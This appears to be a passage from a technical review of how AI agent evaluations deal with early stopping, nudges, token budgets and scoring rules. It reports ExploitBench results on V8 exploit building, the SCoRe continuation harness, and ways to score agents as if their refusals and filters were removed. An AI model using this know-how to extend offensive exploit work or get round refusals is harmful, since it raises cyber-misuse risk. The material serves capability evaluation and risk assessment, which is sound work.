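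Later guides contain similar advice without measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* suggests telling the agent not to ask anyone to confirm its assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and write it down for the user. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* acknowledges that the model may end long tasks before reaching a complete solution, but describes the behaviour as "promptable". It suggests telling the agent to go ahead when an instruction is somewhat ambiguous.

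An instruction to keep working can raise a test score without making the agent better at judging when to ask, as Liu and Han found with GPT-5.4.

Adding instructions doesn't always improve performance. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter opening instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding tests. It also warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe steps that the user expects it to take. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against words like "always" and "never" for judgement calls, including when to keep trying, and recommends explicit stopping conditions. Reusing forceful instructions from 2025 may therefore worsen a 2026 model's performance.

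According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop where the user expects it to continue. To reduce this permission-seeking, OpenAI suggests telling it to finish all the work it is already authorized to do, and to ask for approval only once there is a concrete result to review. Astra can also pause because guidance in the project's files is unclear or conflicting. OpenAI recommends having the model name the file and quote the line that made it pause. In a test, this could help evaluators determine whether the pause came from the model's habits or from a fault in their own materials.

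The harness can also let an agent ask questions without stopping work. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but still waits for the user on consequential decisions.

### Harness defaults

By default, Inspect nudges the agent to continue "using your best judgement", or to submit its answer if it thinks it has finished. Evaluators can change the wording, or write a function that checks each response, even one that calls a tool, and then ends the run, continues silently or sends a message. Such a function could display the remaining budget at regular intervals.

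This default depends on the submit tool. If an evaluator turns that tool off, AISI's Inspect applies native stopping unless the evaluator supplies another rule. Two teams that both keep the default stopping rule could therefore treat the same message differently if only one of them has turned the submit tool off.

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, uses a simulated user. Whenever the agent sends a message instead of an action the harness can carry out, a function written by the evaluator replies. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* gives an example for SWE-bench, in which the reply tells the agent to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable and, in capital letters, never to ask for human help.

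After repeated messages from the agent, the reply also explains how to give up. This saves money on runs that are making no progress, but it gives agents that are inclined to quit a way to do so. According to a comment in the code, the threshold is three attempts to talk to the user, but the code adds the explanation once the log contains two messages from the user's side. The original task may count as one of them. If so, the agent is told how to give up the second time it stops.

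Evaluators can also require checks before a run ends. In Inspect, they can allow several submissions, so that the harness scores each answer and the agent can continue after a wrong one. This helps counter false completion, but it also tells the agent whether its answer was right, which it might not learn in real use. AISI compares it to an engineer who tries several fixes and runs tests to see whether each one worked, which is realistic only for tasks that come with tests.

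Another check uses the agent's own to-do list. The instructions that OpenAI suggests for GPT-5.1 require the agent to complete every item on its list before finishing, or to cancel or postpone the item with a brief reason. An evaluator can find abandoned work by reading the list, but an agent that mistakenly judges a step complete will still tick it off. Liu's experiment avoided this weakness by using software to verify the answer.

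Displaying the budget seems to do little by itself, since Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early in BABA-Bench even with such a display.

### How ExploitBench tests nudges

ExploitBench, from May 2026, compares the same models with and without nudges. According to Cheng and colleagues, it was built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that V8's developers have fixed. The agent gets the faulty version of V8 and the fix, and tries to build an exploit.

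The 16 capabilities that ExploitBench checks for, which it calls flags, fall into five tiers.

| Tier | What the agent has shown |
|---|---|
| 5 | It can make V8 run the faulty code |
| 4 | It can trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash that doesn't happen in the fixed version |
| 3 | It has controlled access to memory inside the barrier that V8 puts around a web page's data |
| 2 | It has access to memory outside that barrier |
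| 1 | It can redirect the program and, at the very top, run any code it likes |

Software checks every capability, with no AI judge. It repeats each check three times with different random values and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. The agent can submit work for grading any number of times, but it gets no credit for a capability it never submitted.

Each run can last up to 300 turns and ends early if the agent reaches the top of the ladder. The designers did not limit tokens or time, because some models write about three times as much per turn as others, and some providers respond much more slowly.

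The designers tested nine models in up to three configurations, which they call arms:

- In the bare arm, the model works in ExploitBench's own harness and receives no messages after the start. All nine models ran in this arm.
- In the nudged arm, the harness is the same but sends messages during the run. All nine models ran in this arm too.
- In the vendor arm, the model works in its developer's own harness. Only GPT-5.5 ran in this arm, using OpenAI's Codex.

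Every model made three attempts at each flaw in each arm, for a total of 2,337 runs. In the main results, a capability counts if the agent demonstrated it in any of the three attempts.

Three events trigger a nudge:

- **Stuck:** the agent has gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading. The harness asks it to submit whatever it has.
- **Wrap-up:** the agent has used 75% of its turns. The harness reports how many are left and asks it to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach.
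- **Voluntary:** the agent has stopped calling tools with turns left. The harness asks it to continue.

Only the voluntary nudge responds to an agent stopping early. The stuck nudge helps an agent get credit for work it has already done, and the wrap-up nudge shows the agent its budget and gives advice on using the remaining turns.

Even in the bare arm, the opening instructions in ExploitBench's own harness tell the agent not to give up. The designers added nudges during the run because some models in early experiments stopped anyway. The comparison therefore measures what these nudges add to the opening instructions, not the effect of encouragement as a whole.

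### What nudging changed

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier in at least one of three attempts. Each cell gives the figure for the bare arm first, then the nudged arm.

| Model | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran any code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $51 → $67 |
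| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $30 → $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $5 → $7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $6 → $7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |

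Nudging seems to have made most agents work longer, since runs became more expensive for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The extra work often achieved little. Haiku 4.5 cost more than three times as much per run but triggered only one more flaw, and Sonnet 4.6 cost almost 50% more but gained nothing at any tier. This suggests that a lack of encouragement wasn't the main limit on these two models.

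GPT-5.5 gained the most, from 13 flaws to 22 at tier 3. Whether chance could explain this gain depends on how much the two sets of flaws overlap, which the totals don't show. If the 22 include all of the original 13, nudging added nine flaws and lost none. Nine changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. With much less overlap, chance would be a more plausible explanation.

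The gain may come from something other than preventing early stops. In the vendor arm, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 20 flaws without any of ExploitBench's nudges, even though agents in Codex can end a run at any time, and it cost only about $10 per run. Codex has its own instructions and manages the context window, while the bare arm does nothing to keep the conversation short. GPT-5.5 may have done badly in the bare arm partly because the harness was poor. The stuck nudge could also explain some of the gain, if GPT-5.5 had built things in the bare arm that it never submitted.

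With Codex, GPT-5.5 also reached the top of the ladder on one flaw, where it had reached only the second-highest step in the bare arm. According to Cheng and colleagues, the public leaderboard lists one model with two such successes in a proprietary harness.

With nudges, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fell by about half at tiers 3 and 4. At tier 5, which requires little more than reading the fix and running the faulty code, they fell from 40 flaws to 29. But the nudged runs had about three times as many connection failures with Google's interface, which ended runs early. In the bare arm, Gemini needed an average of 144 turns to reach even tier 5 when it got there, so a run that failed halfway could easily score nothing. The designers don't establish whether the nudges caused the failures. Until someone repeats the runs without connection failures, Gemini's drop is weak evidence that nudging makes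 the model perform worse.

Mythos Preview reached tier 2 on six more flaws with nudging but ran its own code on two fewer. The wrap-up nudge, which arrives at turn 225 and advises the agent to concentrate on what is still within reach, may explain the drop. In the bare arm, Mythos Preview's successful runs first reached tier 2 at turn 206 on average. Many such runs would still have had most of the last step to do when the nudge arrived, and some agents may have settled for less.

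Chance is a simpler explanation for the difference. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws without nudges, 16 with them, and 21 in at least one of the two arms. This implies that it succeeded on 13 flaws in both arms, five only without nudges and three only with them. If nudging had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 73% of the time.

Accounts differ on who ran these tests. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's designers, who verified the results. The designers state that Anthropic supplied credits for its models and had no involvement in the measurements. The discrepancy matters more when comparing companies than when comparing test arms using the same model.

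These models are no longer the strongest. In September 2026, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the counts above. For instance, the research group Epoch AI plots a leaderboard measure that averages the share of the 16 capabilities an agent demonstrates across its runs. Still, nudges can't improve Astra's perfect score on this benchmark. On a similar set of flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, so early stops could still lower scores there.

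### Should nudged scores count?

ExploitBench treats the arm without nudges as the main result and reports nudged scores separately, because some models follow instructions that arrive in the middle of a run and others ignore them. A nudged score therefore reflects both ability and how well a model follows those instructions. The paper adds that developers can't expect the same nudges to work when they switch models.

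Nudges also raise a concern about training, because developers increasingly use agent benchmarks as a source of rewards. An agent rewarded in nudged runs might learn to rely on the messages, which come from the harness and may be missing when someone uses the agent for real work.

The objection is that the bare score is a mixture too, of ability and willingness to persist. A small extension of the earlier formula for success rates shows that both sides have a point. Suppose that an agent keeps working on its own in a fraction s of its runs, obeys the nudge in a fraction o of the others, and succeeds in a fraction c of all the runs in which it keeps working. Then

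$$\text{bare} = sc, \qquad \text{nudged} = \big(s + (1-s)\,o\big)\,c$$

Two agents that both have c = 50% and s = 40% each score 20% without nudges. If one obeys 90% of nudges and the other obeys 10%, their nudged scores are 47% and 23%. The agents are equally able, and the whole difference comes from obedience, which is what the designers fear.

Now suppose two agents both have c = 50% and obey every nudge, but one always keeps working unprompted and the other does so in only 40% of its runs. With nudges, both score 50%. In the bare arm they score 50% and 20%, a 30-point gap between agents with the same c.

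The formula is generous to nudging, because agents may quit more often on tasks they would have failed anyway.

Which score to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to misuse a model can easily automate a message like "continue", so a risk assessment should use whichever arm gives the higher result. A developer choosing a model needs the score from the harness that will run the finished product. The bare arm is better suited to training and to comparing models under identical conditions, as long as nobody reads its scores as the limit of what a model can do.

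METR's scheme treats giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, which suggests that nudged results should count. But ExploitBench shows that an easy fix may not work for every model. With the same three messages, GPT-5.5 did much better, Sonnet 4.6 did about the same and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse.

Having both arms settles some questions. The designers argue that the eight publicly available models stalled because of limits in their reasoning, not because they ran out of turns, since failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. That counts against a shortage of turns, but agents that quit early would produce the same pattern. The nudged arm is better evidence of reasoning limits. Even when the harness prompted these agents to continue, only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got past V8's barrier, on one flaw each. Mythos Preview got past it on 27. For models of that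 generation, differences in willingness to persist can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

Reporting both arms also gives a better minimum for what a model can do. For Mythos Preview, that minimum is 21 flaws, more than either arm gives alone. But the combined figure comes from six attempts per flaw, while each arm's own figure comes from three, so it would probably have been higher even if the nudges had no effect. Six attempts without nudges would be a fairer comparison.

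A comparison of two arms can't show which of the three nudges mattered. To find out, the designers would need to test each nudge separately and record whether the agent went back to work after it. They could also test a neutral message that gives only the turn number, since any interruption might change what an agent does next.

With a 300-turn limit, an agent that resumes work late in a run may not have enough turns left to finish. Kang and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with up to 2,000 turns.

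## What agents achieve after their first stop

ExploitBench's nudged arm was limited to 300 turns, which leaves little room to see what an agent does after it first tries to quit. Kang and colleagues ran the same 41 tasks for up to 2,000 turns with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. They compared runs that ended when the agent chose to stop with runs that continued past that point.

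Under continuation, the harness answered every stop response with a nudge to keep working, which didn't include the number of turns left. When the conversation reached 850,000 tokens, the model summarised it and started again from the task and the summary. The files it had written stayed in place. Each stop response and each summary used one turn.

### Gains after the first stop

Under native stopping, no run reached the limit of 2,000 turns, so a limit of 20,000 would have produced the same scores. More than 90% of both models' runs ended with a stop response, and the rest ended for technical reasons, such as an error or an overlong response.

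Continuing past the first stop raised the average number of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities achieved per run from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. The DeepSeek averages come from three runs per task and the MiMo averages from only one.

The table shows what happened in the continued runs after the agent first stopped. The "easier" tasks are the 21 where Claude Mythos Preview had managed to run its own code in ExploitBench's earlier tests.

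| Model | Tasks | Runs with a stop | Runs that gained a capability afterwards | Average later gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All 41 | 116 | 53 (46%) | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek | 21 easier | 61 | 34 (56%) | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek | 20 harder | 55 | 19 (35%) | 0.80 |
| MiMo | All 41 | 41 | 22 (54%) | 1.90 |
| MiMo | 21 easier | 62 | 41 (66%) | 2.69 |
| MiMo | 20 harder | 20 | 8 (40%) | 1.55 |

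(MiMo's rows don't add up because the row for the easier tasks includes two extra runs per task.)

These later gains account for about four fifths of the difference in results between the two stopping rules. The rest is probably mostly chance, because the rules are almost identical until a run's first stop.

In about half of the runs, the agent stopped before it had shown everything it could do, and it went on to gain about 3.5 more capabilities on average. In the other half, it gained none, however often the harness nudged it, so an early stop was not a reliable sign of hidden ability. The scoring somewhat inflates the average gain, because an agent that can run arbitrary code gets credit for all 16 capabilities, including any it never demonstrated separately.

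Continuation also combines two changes, nudges and fresh contexts, so the nudges can't take all the credit.

### Why the gains shrink

DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of its turns that were stop responses rose from 1.0% to 41.9%. By then, DeepSeek worked for fewer than two turns on average after a nudge before stopping again. MiMo followed the same pattern, with fewer stops.

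The stops tend to come in clusters. Kang and colleagues call it a stop burst when at least four of an agent's last 20 responses are stop responses. After a burst appeared, agents rarely made further progress before the next summary. DeepSeek made none in 96.1% of 544 such stretches, and MiMo made none in 99.6% of 448. Stricter and looser definitions of a burst gave similar results. In one run, DeepSeek stopped repeatedly without making progress and eventually produced the same sentence in a loop.

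A cluster of stops is a good indicator that a run has stalled, but it may not cause the stall. An agent that has run out of ideas will both stop and fail to progress. Gains are also rare late in any run, so most late stretches would contain none even if clusters were unrelated to progress.

Summaries may add to the problem. When an agent restarts from a summary, it loses the full record of its earlier attempts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them, sometimes including a verdict that a capability is impossible on this task. Kang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, to look for such verdicts in 1,097 summaries. Two of the researchers then checked 50 of them and judged 92% of the labels correct. At least one verdict of "impossible" appeared in 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's.

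Agents stopped sooner after restarting from a summary that contained such a verdict. In contexts where DeepSeek stopped at all, it worked for an average of 66 turns before its first stop if the summary contained a verdict, and 116 if it didn't. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109.

Agents were certainly wrong some of the times they declared a capability impossible. DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had declared impossible, and MiMo achieved 13.7%. In other runs of the same tasks, where they made no such declaration, DeepSeek achieved the same capabilities 21.8% of the time and MiMo 28.7%.

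Agents succeeded about half as often in runs with a verdict, but the way successes were counted would produce some gap even if verdicts had no effect. Kang and colleagues counted only successes after the verdict in runs that had one, but counted successes at any time in the other runs, including the early turns in which agents make most of their gains. An agent that achieved a capability in turn 150 had no reason to declare it impossible later, so its success could count only for the runs without a verdict. The researchers also caution that difficult tasks or earlier progress may explain the links between repeated stops, verdicts and stalled runs.

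### Restarting at clusters

To find out whether these patterns matter, the researchers built SCoRe, a harness that responds to them. It changes plain continuation in two ways. First, it has the agent summarise its work and restart as soon as a cluster of stops appears, instead of waiting for the context to fill up. Second, the summary must separate any verdict of "impossible" from the established facts and mark it as unproven. Neither change involves further training.

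On the 21 easier tasks, the paper compared SCoRe with other ways of managing a long run. "Coverage" is the share of the 16 capabilities that the agent demonstrated in at least one of three runs, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | DeepSeek: capabilities per run | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: cost per run | MiMo: capabilities per run | MiMo: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native stopping | 3.51 | 25.3% | $0.21 | 4.10 | 32.4% |
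| Plain continuation | 5.95 | 49.1% | $3.36 | 6.38 | 53.3% |
| Erasing the history and keeping only successful code | 5.17 | 40.2% | $3.24 | not tested | not tested |
| Handing subtasks to separate branches | 5.89 | 47.3% | $3.54 | not tested | not tested |
| Letting the agent decide when to summarise | 4.17 | 31.8% | $2.57 | not tested | not tested |
| SCoRe | 6.65 | 51.8% | $2.82 | 7.62 | 67.0% |

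With SCoRe, DeepSeek achieved arbitrary code execution on two of the 21 tasks and MiMo on five. Neither model achieved it on any task under native stopping.

Every method that kept agents going beat native stopping. SCoRe's lead over plain continuation is less certain. For DeepSeek, the lead was 0.70 capabilities, on tasks whose results varied widely. It grew to 1.54 when the model could write its summaries in any format, but disappeared when the harness summarised at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000. At the lower threshold, plain continuation averaged 5.68 capabilities and SCoRe 5.49. The token limit triggered most of SCoRe's restarts there, before a cluster had formed, so the two methods behaved similarly.

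The researchers also tested each of SCoRe's two changes without the other. With only the restarts at clusters, DeepSeek averaged 6.14 capabilities, slightly above plain continuation's 5.95. With only the marking of verdicts as unproven, it averaged 5.32, below plain continuation. The marking may help only an agent that restarts often, or chance may have produced some of these differences. Either way, the experiment gives little evidence that verdicts of "impossible" alone were holding agents back.

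A simpler explanation for SCoRe's lead is that agents spent more of their turns working with it. Stop responses took up 32.6% of DeepSeek's turns under plain continuation and 4.2% with SCoRe, a difference of more than 500 turns in every 2,000.

### Is it just the extra money?

A DeepSeek run cost 16 times as much with plain continuation as with native stopping, and 13 times as much with SCoRe. For the price of one SCoRe run, an evaluator could do 13 separate runs with native stopping and combine their results. Kang and colleagues gave the methods equal turn limits, not equal budgets, so they didn't directly compare these two ways of spending the money.

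Going by the reported figures, 13 separate DeepSeek runs with native stopping would probably do worse than a single run with SCoRe. One run with native stopping demonstrated about 22% of the capabilities on average, and three together demonstrated 25%. If each further tripling of the number of runs added three or four percentage points, 13 runs would reach about 30%. A single run with SCoRe reached 42%. This extrapolation is rough, but DeepSeek seems to have quit at much the same obstacles each time.

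MiMo's 67.0% with SCoRe is higher than the 58.6% that the researchers calculated for GPT-5.5, a stronger model, on the same 21 tasks. But GPT-5.5's runs came from ExploitBench's nudged arm, with 300 turns and no summaries. MiMo had nearly seven times as many turns and a better harness, so its higher score doesn't establish that it is the better model. Under the same conditions as GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview reached 91.1%, far above anything MiMo achieved with more turns.

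The extra cost would hardly deter someone who wanted to misuse these models, since a SCoRe run cost only $2.82 with DeepSeek and $14.56 with MiMo.

### What larger token budgets reveal

AISI studied the same problem by raising the budget and measuring how scores changed. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, in which agents had up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. The extra budget substantially raised the success rates of both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

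Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, but the tenth doubling costs 512 times as much as the first. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but an evaluator testing the limit of a model's ability may need a larger one.

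Token budgets have an especially large effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that an agent would complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026.

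The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the horizon grows about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that seemed to double every five months with the smaller budget would double about every three months with the larger one.

A small token budget limits agents most on long tasks, because those need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on an hour-long task, and that a week of work would take billions. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

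More tokens don't help every model finish. AISI reports that with a limit of 100 million tokens on *The Last Ones*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The strongest current models seem to have little trouble with persistence. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised a much better defended network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

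### When agents leave the budget unused

A larger budget can help only the runs that would otherwise have hit the limit. Suppose that an agent would need K tokens to solve a task, and that it stops for good after T tokens if nothing else ends the run. With a budget of B tokens, its success rate is

$$S(B) = P\big(K \le \min(B, T)\big)$$

Raising the budget from B₁ to B₂ leaves every run that has already ended unchanged, so

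$$S(B_2) - S(B_1) \le P(T > B_1)$$

The gain can't exceed the share of runs still going at the old limit. In the experiment with native stopping, that share was zero. (The formula assumes that an agent can't lose credit for a solution once it has found it.)

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) provides the figures needed to apply this rule. The researchers tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. After each answer, the harness prompted the agent to improve it or try something quite different, and ended the run if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The table covers the runs in which the harness also showed the agent whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, a partial score.

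| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Gain in percentage points | Runs solved | Runs ended by repetition | Runs that used the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16K | 10M | 0.5 | scored by degree | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64K | 5M | 15.5 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
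| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.9 | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.2 | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

The last column is the most that a still larger token budget could add under the same rules. This is 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.2 on TerminalBench, where all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath show large gains because their usual budgets are small and stopped agents that still had new answers to try.

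AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table's figures differ because they start from budgets that were already large.

An agent that repeats an answer hasn't necessarily reached its limit. The harness ended these runs without trying a fresh context, though a fresh context helped DeepSeek and MiMo. Feedback also helps, because learning that an answer is wrong gives an agent a reason to use the rest of its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further answers added 25.2 percentage points when agents knew whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't.

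Studies of other tasks show that agents differ widely in how soon they stop. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million tokens. The harness cut off 21 of 60 runs at that limit, and some of those agents did much better without it. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often stopped early, and once submitted a partial file of 49 answers after using about 1% of its tokens.

Agents may have a typical amount of work after which they stop. *Compiled Agency* (2026) had agents develop programs that play computer games, without telling them of any budget. In 91% of the sessions on one game, the agent never saw a result showing it had solved the task. These sessions tended to end after an amount of work that depended on the model. Many models finished by testing an unchanged program once more, usually under conditions they had already tried. OpenAI's Astra was the exception and never stopped after a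 failed test.

Training could produce such a habit. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a cap on answer length. The models became more accurate with budgets near the cap, but afterwards they used few tokens beyond it, even when they were free to. With large budgets, they did worse than before the training. The experiment did not involve agents with tools, so it remains to be seen whether they pick up turn limits in the same way.

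### When more work stops helping

ExploitBench and McFadyen and colleagues both score an agent by its best result at any point, so extra work can't lower its score, as it can under other scoring rules. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) forced agents to work until they had used a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, partly because they abandoned correct answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

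Counting the best result makes sense for exploits, since an attacker needs only one that works and can test whether it does. It makes less sense for tasks such as medical advice, where the user may be unable to tell which of several answers is best.

Even where more work helps, continuing a run may not be the best use of the tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving, but ever more slowly, and past a certain point, using tokens on a fresh attempt brought a larger gain than using the same number to continue the old one.

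Fresh attempts help more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% with the single run to 61% with the ten shorter ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to build on its own earlier work, it rose only from 67% to 70%. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when they had to start again.

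Published results often omit the information needed to tell whether a budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks or on AISI's cyber tasks. They found no stated token limit in 69% of them and no stated turn limit in 93%.

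## How counting rules change success rates and time horizons

After finding the runs that ended early, an evaluator still has to decide how to count them. As with nudged scores, the right rule depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure what the agent does as sold or what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals, filters and other stops.

| How the run ended | Score for the agent as sold | Score for the agent with its stops removed |
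|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the task | Success | Success |
| The agent failed after a full attempt | Failure | Failure |
| The agent refused, or a filter blocked it | Failure | Unknown until the evaluator repeats the run without the refusal or filter |
| The agent waited for an answer | Failure if it will work unattended, otherwise unknown until someone answers | Unknown until someone answers |
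| The agent gave up | Failure | Unknown until the evaluator has it continue |
| The sandbox or connection crashed | None, repeat the run | None, repeat the run |

When evaluators can't repeat runs with unknown results, they have to leave those runs out or assume a result for them to get a single percentage.

### One set of runs, four success rates

The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds in 40, refuses in 30, stalls after asking a question in 10 and fails after a full attempt in 20.

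| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Leave out refusals | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| Leave out refusals and stalls | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| Assume that every stopped run would have succeeded | 80 of 100 | 80% |

For a customer who leaves the agent unattended, the relevant success rate is 40%. If someone is there to reply, some of the 10 stalls may become successes, so the rate lies between 40% and 50%. The 57% rate is useful to a customer whose work never triggers a refusal and is about as hard as the tasks the agent accepted.

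None of these rates directly measures what the agent could do with its stops removed. That depends on r, the share of the 40 stopped runs that would have succeeded:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{40 + 40r}{100}$$

The true success rate can't be lower than 40% or higher than 80%. Leaving out the stopped runs amounts to assuming that r, the success rate they would have had if the agent had continued, is 67%, the same as in the runs where the agent made a full attempt. If the agent tends to refuse harder tasks, r will be lower. At r = 25%, the true rate is 50%, so a reported rate of 67% is 17 points too high. If the agent tends to refuse easier tasks, the reported rate is too low. At r = 90%, the true rate is 76%.

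Leaving out refusals can also make one of two equally able agents look much better than the other. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and both agents solve 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones when they try. One agent tries everything and scores 50%. The other refuses every hard task, so it scores 40% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out.

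An evaluator can estimate r by repeating some of the stopped runs with the stop removed. If the evaluator repeats 20 of the 40 stopped runs and the agent succeeds in 8, the best estimate of r is 40%, and the overall rate is about 56%. Twenty runs is a small sample, so r could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, but the range for the overall rate still narrows from 40–80% to roughly 48–66%. An evaluator who can't repeat any runs can still publish the wider range and the number of runs of each kind, so that readers can apply their own counting rule.

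### Refusals and repeated attempts

How much refusals lower Pass@10 depends on how they are spread across tasks, as with AISI's model B4. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds in 20% of its runs and so has a Pass@10 of about 89%.

If an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task every time it tries, its Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it refuses 30% of its runs at random, its chance of success in each run falls to 0.7 × 20% = 14%, and its Pass@10 falls to 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. If it instead always refuses the same 30% of tasks, repetition helps only with the other 70%, and its average Pass@10 across all tasks is 0.7 × 89%, or about 62%.

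| | Success rate per run | Pass@10 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 30% of runs refused at random | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| The same 30% of tasks always refused | 14% | 62% | 70% |

The success rate per run is 14% in both cases with refusals, so it doesn't show whether an agent refuses at random or always refuses the same tasks. With enough attempts, random refusals no longer affect the result, while an agent that always refuses the same tasks never completes more than 70% of the full set. The difference matters for misuse because an attacker can try again after a random refusal.

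A low Pass@10 doesn't prove that an agent is refusing, though. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also succeeds in 20% of its runs, but its Pass@10 is only 20%. Counting refusals for each task is a better check. If an agent refused 30% of its runs at random, it would refuse eight or more of ten attempts on only about one task in 600. An evaluator who finds many such tasks can conclude that the agent objects to something about those tasks.

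Leaving out refused runs causes another problem when the agent always refuses the same tasks, because those tasks have no attempts left and drop out of the results. The reported Pass@10 is then 89%, the same as for an agent that never refuses.

### What abandoned runs do to a time horizon

In one common form of the curve behind a time horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

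$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P(t) is 50% when t = h. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 0.6, the odds of success fall by almost half each time task length doubles.

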